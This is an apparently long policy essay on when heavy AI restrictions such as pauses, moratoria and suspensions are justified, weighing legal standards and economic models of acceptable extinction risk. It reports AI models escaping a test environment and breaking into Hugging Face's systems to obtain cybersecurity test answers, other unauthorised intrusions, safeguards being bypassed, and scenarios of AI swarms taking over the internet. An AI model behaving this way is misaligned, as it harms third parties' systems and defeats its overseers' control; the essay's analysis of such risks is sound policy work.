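# When heavy restrictions on AI are justified, and how to make them graduated and reversible

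## What a heavy restriction on AI is, and why the question is now live

A heavy restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that stops or sharply cuts an AI activity people would otherwise carry on. Examples include a ban on one use of AI, a cap on the size of new models, and a complete halt to their development. A requirement to publish a safety plan is not a heavy restriction, because a company can publish the plan and go on as before. By the end of 2026, a US senator, the heads of several AI companies, dozens of civil society groups and the plaintiffs in a California lawsuit had all asked for AI to slow down or stop, though they meant different things by it.

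Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, a few companies build them, mainly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

### Training, release, running and use

A government can restrict any one of four stages in the life of an AI model without restricting the others. A developer trains the model by running an enormous computation over a large body of data, then releases it to the public or to chosen customers. Somebody runs the model, which engineers call inference, and people use it for a purpose such as reading X-rays or screening loan applications. The choice of stage greatly affects who bears the burden of the restriction and how hard it is to enforce.

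The best-known proposal to limit training is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) pointed out that existing products would stay on the market and that very few organisations could train at that scale. Inspectors would therefore have few places to watch. The institute suggested training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to create a model, as the measure. Such a limit forgoes whatever the untrained models would have done, and because that loss lies in the future, it is easy to ignore and hard to estimate.

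Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and to split it into restricted tiers. Such a limit on release causes fairly little trouble, because customers keep the older model in the meantime and officials have only one company to deal with. But the company's own staff and systems can still run the new model. A limit on release also comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), since nobody can recall the copies.

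Around the same time, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and then restored access. Limiting the running of a model in this way is more disruptive per day than delaying a release, because people may have built their work around the model. A company that hosts its own model can switch it off in an afternoon, but a model whose weights sit on thousands of private machines is much harder to switch off.

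Limits on use can be narrower than limits on developers, but they are harder to enforce. A legislature can forbid AI in one kind of medical decision and leave all other uses alone. This does little harm if doctors can do the job without AI, and a great deal if they cannot. To enforce the ban, the regulator has to monitor every hospital in the country instead of five developers, and those hospitals may still be using the same general-purpose model for permitted tasks such as drafting letters.

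### What makes a restriction graduated or reversible

A graduated restriction has several levels, and whoever administers it tightens or loosens it step by step as the evidence changes. GPT-5.6 had tiers, but it is less clear whether they were adjusted step by step in response to evidence, since Nolan describes an administration restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules and little transparency. Under those conditions, a developer cannot tell which test result would move its model up or down a tier. Fixing that requires a trigger, which is an observation agreed in advance that puts a restriction in force or tightens it.

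A reversible restriction is one that the authorities can lift later without excessive harm or expense, under conditions fixed in advance. Anthropic's suspension ended within weeks, so it could be undone, but a limit that ends when officials change their minds gives everyone else little to plan around. With a relaxation condition, an event agreed in advance that loosens the limit, the developer knows what to work towards and the public knows what it will get before the limit is lifted.

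A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, with or without a fixed end date. The 2023 letter called for one with a minimum length. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### From the 2023 letter to the Hugging Face incident

In 2023 the institute complained that laboratories were racing one another and that nobody was planning for the result. It hoped they would use the proposed six-month pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, while governments began to track large pools of computing power. It conceded that the full programme would take longer. As a precedent, it cited the halt that biologists placed on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, which led to the Asilomar conference of 1975 and a set of rules for doing the work safely. By the institute's count, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors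 signed within days, but the laboratories went on training models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a later statement from the same group against a race to superintelligence (AI that outthinks people at nearly every mental task). The Decoder quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that this statement was a proposal to require adequate safety first, and not even "a moratorium in the usual sense".

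An accident changed the debate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that two of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol; the other, as Nolan recounts, was a stronger research system that OpenAI had kept in-house. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated the research system and cut off its researchers' access to it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes four other cases, in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and a testing incident at Meta.

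Only a limit on training the research system, or on running it inside the company, could have prevented the incident. A limit on release would not have, because the system did its damage during a test.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, which they said the world lacked. They did not ask anyone to slow down. By November the statement had 1,386 signatories, according to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026).

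### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed that statement. On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies must now improve their models more slowly. The first reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Amodei says this has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It hurt nobody and cost little, but he reasons that a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment (the gap between what the developers intended and what the system pursued) could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, though this is the forecast of one well-placed person. The incident is evidence that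 agents will attack systems nobody asked them to attack, but it is rather weaker evidence about how soon they could do so on that scale.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

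This is a good answer to the case for a pause as a research opportunity, but a weaker one to the Future of Life Institute's main case, which was about institutions. Rules for tracking computing power and ways of checking that a rival has slowed down could be studied without highly capable models. Three years later, the laboratories' own staff were reporting that these tools still did not exist, though a six-month pause might well not have produced them either.

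His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
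3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of this halts training, and Amodei says the first two steps can achieve only a limited slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) highlights a passage in which Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.

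Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed by evening. It is hard to say how much they agreed on. In Altman's version, as described in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), progress will stay rapid but run slower than it could, because safety checks and monitoring take time. Amodei wants companies to agree on limits to the rate itself. A company could satisfy Altman's description without accepting any numerical limit. Later in the month, world leaders at the United Nations also called for pacing. Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but asked for something more practical.

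### A moratorium call, an accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September more than 60 organisations and experts, by the count in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, demanded an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. They also asked investors to stop financing it. The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), and it sets five conditions for ending the halt:

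- independent assessment of advanced models before release, against internationally agreed standards, with certified means of containing them and shutting them down;
- disclosure of what companies spend on safety and on development, and of serious incidents and failed tests;
- continuing human rights and environmental checks, with civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives;
- a prohibition on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment;
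- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, health and finance among them.

This proposal comes closer than any other in the public debate to a moratorium with conditions for relaxing it, and it deserves credit for including any. An outsider could already check some of the conditions. Others depend on international standards that governments have yet to negotiate, so the halt could last for years even if no company is at fault. The signatories might reply that they intend this, because governments will negotiate faster while the industry is stopped.

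The same day, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino lists the four layers that companies should have: internal controls that monitor what their models can do and keep them from hacking other systems; an internal team that checks whether those controls work; an independent outside auditor who checks the same thing; and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, records Amodei calling it only "a start". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety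 accord*, observes that several of the practices were already in place at the companies. OpenAI's had not kept its models away from Hugging Face. The accord may still do some good, particularly through the outside auditors, but it is not a heavy restriction because it doesn't oblige anyone to stop anything.

Six weeks later, on 12 November, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The claim rests on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. It lists five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze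 Frontier AI* (2026): recursive self-improvement, building AI at least as capable as people, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack others' computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Much of the complaint consists of the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go very badly. These warnings show that the executives took the risk seriously, but the court must decide whether they also show an unlawful practice. It had not ruled as of 13 November.

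A separate suit, which Bot Mutiny also mentions, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Amodei's plan asks for government help with this kind of legal difficulty. Some of these companies also face the other case, for going too fast.

### Where the camps stand

Supporters of a moratorium want development to stop until binding safeguards exist. They include the signatories of the September call and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

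The pacing camp, which includes Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, wants AI capabilities to keep growing at a rate that safety work can match. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their proposal would otherwise look like an attempt to get regulation written in their favour.

A third group works on specific rules, such as independent testing, incident reporting and liability, and doesn't try to change the overall speed of development. The closest statements of its position are the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which treats the summer's incidents as a "warning shot", and three open letters, two on outside evaluation and one on human rights. Pielemeier compares the three letters with the laboratory employees' statement and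 finds surprisingly similar worries in all four, but few people who signed more than one.

Opponents of any coordinated slowdown say each company already has enough reason to be careful. Zuckerberg points to legal liability, and Huang says market forces make new laws unnecessary. Others, including Sacks, add that a slowdown mainly helps China. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but that argument does not apply to the year or two Amodei has in mind.

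The camps' positions overlap more than their slogans do. Amodei and Musk signed the accord, and OpenAI supports both pacing and mandatory national safety requirements. Anyone deciding whether to restrict AI heavily would first need to settle what must be shown to justify a restriction, then weigh the danger against what would be lost through delay. They would also need to assess economic necessity, meaning whether removing a given use of AI would stop an essential function that nothing else could take over in time, and how much of the economy depends on AI in this way today. Only then does it make sense to choose a level of restriction, set the triggers that bring it in and the conditions that loosen it, and watch for ways it can fail or do harm.

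## What has to be shown before a heavy restriction is justified

Arguments over AI often draw on four standards for deciding when a government may stop people from doing something dangerous. Proportionality comes from European public law, the precautionary principle from environmental policy, option value from economics, and the rule against prior restraint from American free-speech law. People who agree about how dangerous a model is can still disagree about restricting it because they apply different standards.

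### Proportionality

Courts in Europe and many other places review a restriction in four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the government is pursuing something it is entitled to pursue, such as public safety.
2. Suitability: the measure actually helps to achieve that aim.
3. Least restrictive means: no milder measure would achieve the same aim.
4. Fair balance: the burden on the people affected is not out of proportion to the benefit.

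Courts usually call the least-restrictive-means step "necessity", which has nothing to do with whether the economy needs a given use of AI.

A ban on using AI to screen job applicants, for example, has a clearly legitimate aim if it is meant to prevent discrimination. The ban is suitable only if the software discriminates more than the people who would replace it. If regular audits would catch the bias just as well, the ban isn't justified, because audits are less restrictive. If they wouldn't, the court still has to weigh the protection of applicants against the extra cost and delay for employers.

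With catastrophic risks, the case for a heavy restriction depends largely on how the government words its aim. Eliminating all risk from new models would require at least a halt to training, while outside testing might be enough to keep the risk tolerable. The EU's Court of Justice also gives lawmakers considerable room on complex technical matters, usually striking down legislation only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

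The EU AI Act has proportionality built into it. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" ones and leaves most alone. Even some of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to deal with serious crimes, terrorist threats or missing people if they can show that the use is necessary and proportionate.

Lawmakers disagreed more about the high-risk systems. The European Commission's 2021 draft told developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the phrase to the rules for medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that cost should not be considered. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

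Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer the test of reasonableness from negligence law, which weighs four things: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the activity's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths but make driving nearly useless.

The final Act requires developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to ensure that any remaining risk is "acceptable". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets this as the safety engineering rule of "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This reading is sensible, but the phrase "technically feasible" has no explicit cost limit, and a stricter court could interpret it differently.

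Read literally, a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" leads to a ban, since the surest way to reduce a system's risk is never to run it. A reasonableness standard can also lead to a ban because, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, a developer may do everything feasible and still have a system whose dangers outweigh its benefits.

### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. It holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this form, which lets governments act early but doesn't require them to. The strong form appears in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmental campaigners issued in 1998. It calls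 for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity.

EU practice takes a middle position, requiring some evidence of risk but not proof of harm. Under the Commission's 2000 guidance, officials should keep precautionary measures proportionate, compare the consequences of acting and not acting, and revise the measures as evidence comes in. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed (the *Pfizer* case), although scientists had not settled whether it endangered people. The judges added that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified the ban.

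Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. For example, a new drug's side effects may kill people if a regulator approves it quickly, but patients may die waiting if the regulator holds it back, so the principle forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice the risks of new things and overlook the risks of going without them.

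The objection applies both to restricting AI and to waiting to restrict it. A halt to training could delay a medical treatment or deprive defenders of a tool for finding security flaws. But *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, warns that delaying a restriction also "carries its own risks".

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. He argued that regulators should take very bad outcomes seriously even when they are unlikely, count the full expected loss, and pay something extra as insurance. When nobody can put a probability on the catastrophe, he thought it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He was cautious about maximin because precautions can be ruinously expensive or cause catastrophes themselves.

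In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, proposed that maximin, or choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is reasonable only under certain conditions. Reliable probabilities must be lacking, the risky options must have outcomes people cannot accept, and people must care fairly little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Supporters and opponents of a moratorium on AI disagree about the last condition. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon cares a great deal about what a halt would forgo. Maximin will appeal more to people who are not already ill and who think a halt would delay those cures by only a few years.

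### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the decision whether to develop a piece of wild land. A developer can build on preserved land later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it is built on. An ordinary comparison of expected benefits ignores this difference, so it makes building look better than it is.

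Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow publication. In the first year the model brings benefits worth 10. In the second year there is a 70% chance that it proves safe and brings another 40, and a 30% chance that it proves dangerous and does damage worth 60. If the government waits a year, testers will find out whether the model is safe.

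| Choice | First year | Second year if safe | Second year if dangerous | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 40 | −60 | 20 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 0 | 40 | 0 | 28 |

Waiting is better than publishing now because it gives up 10 in the first year but avoids an expected loss of 18 (30% of 60) in the second. Publishing now is still better than never publishing.

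More generally, waiting is the better choice when *p × q × L* is greater than *B*. Here *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *q* is the chance that testers would discover the danger during the wait, *L* is the damage, and *B* is the benefit given up by waiting. The table assumes that testers always succeed. If they would catch only half the dangerous models, waiting prevents an expected loss of 9 but gives up a benefit of 10, so the government should allow publication at once. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 pause proposal was in effect that *q* was close to zero.

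The result also depends on publication being irreversible. If the company keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers, it can start now, collect the 10, and switch the model off after a year if it proves dangerous. This option is worth 38, more than any option in the table.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. Legion, a small American company whose developers work in Canada, sued after US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026. It argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", as quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026). Legion had an interest in saying so, but its economic argument is sound. If waiting a year permanently cut the value of a safe model from 40 to 25, the expected total from waiting would fall to 17.5, less than the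 total from publishing now.

### Prior restraint

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, government orders that forbid a publication before it appears. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

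The government has met something like that standard once. In 1979 a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Another newspaper then printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat a scheme for classifying AI research, similar to the one for nuclear research, as a prior restraint of the most suspect kind. In 1979 the government could cite the destruction a hydrogen bomb causes, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. The government can now cite the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened after they wrote, but the damage was small.

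It is less clear whether the models themselves count as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required an arms-export licence to publish his encryption program. The courts sided with him on the human-readable code, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which people don't read.

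They are more optimistic about requiring a licence before a model is released. Courts accept licensing of protected speech if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, a judge can review it, and the government has to justify any refusal. They think an outright moratorium would be riskier.

If the restriction targets particular content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, it must also be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule faces an easier test and need not be the least restrictive means. A ceiling on training compute, which mentions no subject, could therefore fare better in court than a narrower ban on dangerous answers. That would seem odd to someone applying proportionality, because the ceiling would stop far more activity.

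Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, would let the government restrict AI less. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data or designs guardrails. If he is right, many safety rules would interfere with speech.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on either software or AI outputs, and the early cases give little guidance. For example, xAI sued over a Minnesota law that sets penalties of $500,000 per violation for software that makes fake nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and the company has appealed.

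### Who has to prove what

When evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Proportionality and the First Amendment require the government to justify its restriction, while strong precaution requires the developer to justify the activity.

The argument for making developers show safety first is that they know the most about their models and collect the profits, while other people bear much of the risk. Drug companies already have to run trials before selling a medicine, and aircraft makers have to get their designs certified. Mark and Scher add that governments tend to act after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI might leave no chance to act afterward.

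Some supporters of a ban think they can meet the burden of proof. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, accepts that the bar for state intervention should not be low and argues that superintelligence clears any reasonable one. It adds that a ban would hardly affect ordinary people today, because a frontier model requires an enormous number of specialised chips. If chips and algorithms keep improving, it argues, people may be able to do dangerous work on a laptop in ten years, and a ban would then have to be much more intrusive. This is a good reason, if there is going to be a ban, to impose it early, but it does not show that there should be one.

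Putting the whole burden of proof on developers is a problem because nobody has agreed what evidence would be enough. A drug trial tests for a defined outcome in a defined disease, whereas a general-purpose model has millions of uses. If no evidence could ever satisfy the regulator, a licensing system has the same effect as a moratorium. Supporters of a moratorium may be content with that, but they should be open about the effect of the system they are supporting.

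A licensing law of this kind could also conflict with the First Amendment, since the government must justify refusing a licence for protected speech. One way to avoid both problems is to require developers to produce the evidence, including failed tests, and give outside experts access, while the government must show from that evidence that a restriction is warranted. This works badly for dangers that no existing test can detect, which worry supporters of a ban most.

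### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI should be understood as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. They think governments should try to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

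They also distrust the probabilities people attach to AI catastrophes. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their point that an insurer can set prices from past accidents, but nobody has comparable data for AI. If so, nobody can estimate *p* in the option value formula with any confidence. The risk could still be high, and under Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm, missing probabilities can be a reason for more caution.

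Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. The essay calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

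Their main practical argument is that restrictions on release gain little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more, a government would also have to control open models and ordinary customer access, and eventually what researchers may publish. They would rather fund security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

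The essay's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws faster than any human, and defenders have made good use of them. The essay concedes that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that a similar period could follow now.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports the case for resilience up to a point, since the company contained it with its own defences. But Hugging Face is a technology company with good engineers, unlike a rural hospital. Mark and Scher doubt that resilience would be possible at all against a system that exceeds general human intelligence.

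The argument about months is also weaker against limits on training than against limits on release. If the leading companies stop at a given capability level, imitators can reach that level but can't copy a model that nobody has built. The limit would have to cover the imitators too, which is hard for different reasons.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience, the alternative they propose, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. So a government that rejects a restriction may end up without resilience either. Their argument is also narrower than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

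### The four standards applied to a suspension power

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict an AI model temporarily. The government would have to disclose its actions, courts could review them, and Congress might be able to overrule them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt from abroad counts as an export, since the user never receives the model itself.

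The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

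Suppose the government had used the proposed power to suspend Fable 5 for the nineteen days it was offline. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but a court would have reason to check whether it was the government's real aim, because a federal judge found in a separate case that earlier government sanctions against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation (as described by the law firm Jones Walker).

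Whether the suspension was suitable depends on whose account of the facts is right. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, suspending Fable alone would hardly have slowed an attacker. The new filters Fable came back with were also a milder remedy. The Commerce Department had reviewed their settings, according to the blog post *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*. If Anthropic could have installed the filters without taking the model down, the suspension was disproportionate, but if it did refuse to install them, a short suspension is easier to defend.

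A strong precautionary principle would easily justify the government's suspension, since Anthropic could not have proved that nobody would get past its safeguards again. But Sunstein's objection is serious here. The digital-rights group EFF cites an open letter in which security experts complained that the order kept defenders from using the best models to find flaws before attackers did. Sunstein's own principle for catastrophic harm would support the suspension only if something close to Sacks's account were true.

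Option value supports the restriction more than one might expect. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model later because it kept the weights on its own servers, which weakens the case for acting at once. But a major cyberattack in the meantime might have been impossible to undo. The wait was also short, at nineteen days, and the testers had a good chance of learning something because they had a specific weakness to investigate. The delay looks reasonable for most customers, though not for Legion if its complaint was accurate.

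If a model's answers count as speech, the First Amendment question is mostly about procedure. The June order came in a confidential letter with no published standard, and a court that treated it as a licensing scheme would probably have rejected it. The think tank's version provides for disclosure and judicial review, but Congress would still have to write clear criteria and set a deadline for decisions. A side-by-side test of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could have largely settled whether the suspension was proportionate, but it would not have fixed the problem of the order's secrecy.

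## Weighing the danger against the cost of delay

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how high a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get 0.28% under their preferred assumptions. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets about 97% in his simplest model. Neither figure depends on how dangerous AI is. The two papers make different assumptions about what people would gain from AI, how much the gain is worth, and whose lives count.

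### Growiec and Prettner's planner

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Consumption keeps growing by 1.75% a year if the planner decides against it. If the planner goes ahead, AI takes over society's main decisions. Consumption then grows by 30% a year if the AI's goals match human interests, but everyone dies at once if they don't.

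The planner adds up humanity's well-being over all future time:

*W* = ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) × *u*(*C*(*t*)) *dt*

Here *C*(*t*) is consumption in year *t*, and *u* is the well-being people get from it, with death counting as zero. The discount rate *ρ*, set at 3% a year, makes later years count for less. If *p* is the chance that everyone dies, developing AI is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *W*(with AI) is greater than *W*(without AI). The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

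*p* = 1 − *W*(without AI) / *W*(with AI)

The answer depends mostly on the shape of *u*:

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

Risk aversion, *θ*, sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *θ* is 1.5, well-being can never exceed 2, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of people's behaviour put risk aversion above 1.

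With these assumptions, the planner should develop AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its tables and summary of results give 0.28%.) The cut-off rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner should develop it only if that would take at least 196 years.

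Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world should spend far more on safety research. Even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That calculation assumes the money would remove the risk, which nobody currently knows how to do.

The 0.28% figure also assumes that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which *u* is zero, a ratio implied by the published results. Well-being is then already at 99.5% of its maximum, so even unlimited wealth could add only about half a percent. A planner with these values would be foolish to risk everyone's life for more consumption. But they would also value one year of life at more than 400 years of consumption, and people don't behave as if they valued life that highly.

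### Jones on wealth and longer lives

A year of life is more usually valued at six years of consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates this by dividing about $250,000, a standard American estimate of the value of a year of life, by average annual consumption of about $40,000. Using this figure in Growiec and Prettner's equation, with everything else unchanged, raises their cut-off from 0.28% to about 16%.

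Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a ban). A group of professional-grade forecasters gave 0.38%, and Amodei's estimates run from 10% to 25%. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%, even the forecasters should oppose development, but if it is 16%, they should support it, and Amodei could support or oppose it because his range includes the cut-off.

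In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year of use. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With risk aversion of 1, they should use it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of one in three. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start at either level of risk aversion.

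His second model has a single risk at the start, like Growiec and Prettner's. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even if AI made consumption infinite, the highest acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1%, because well-being still has an upper limit.

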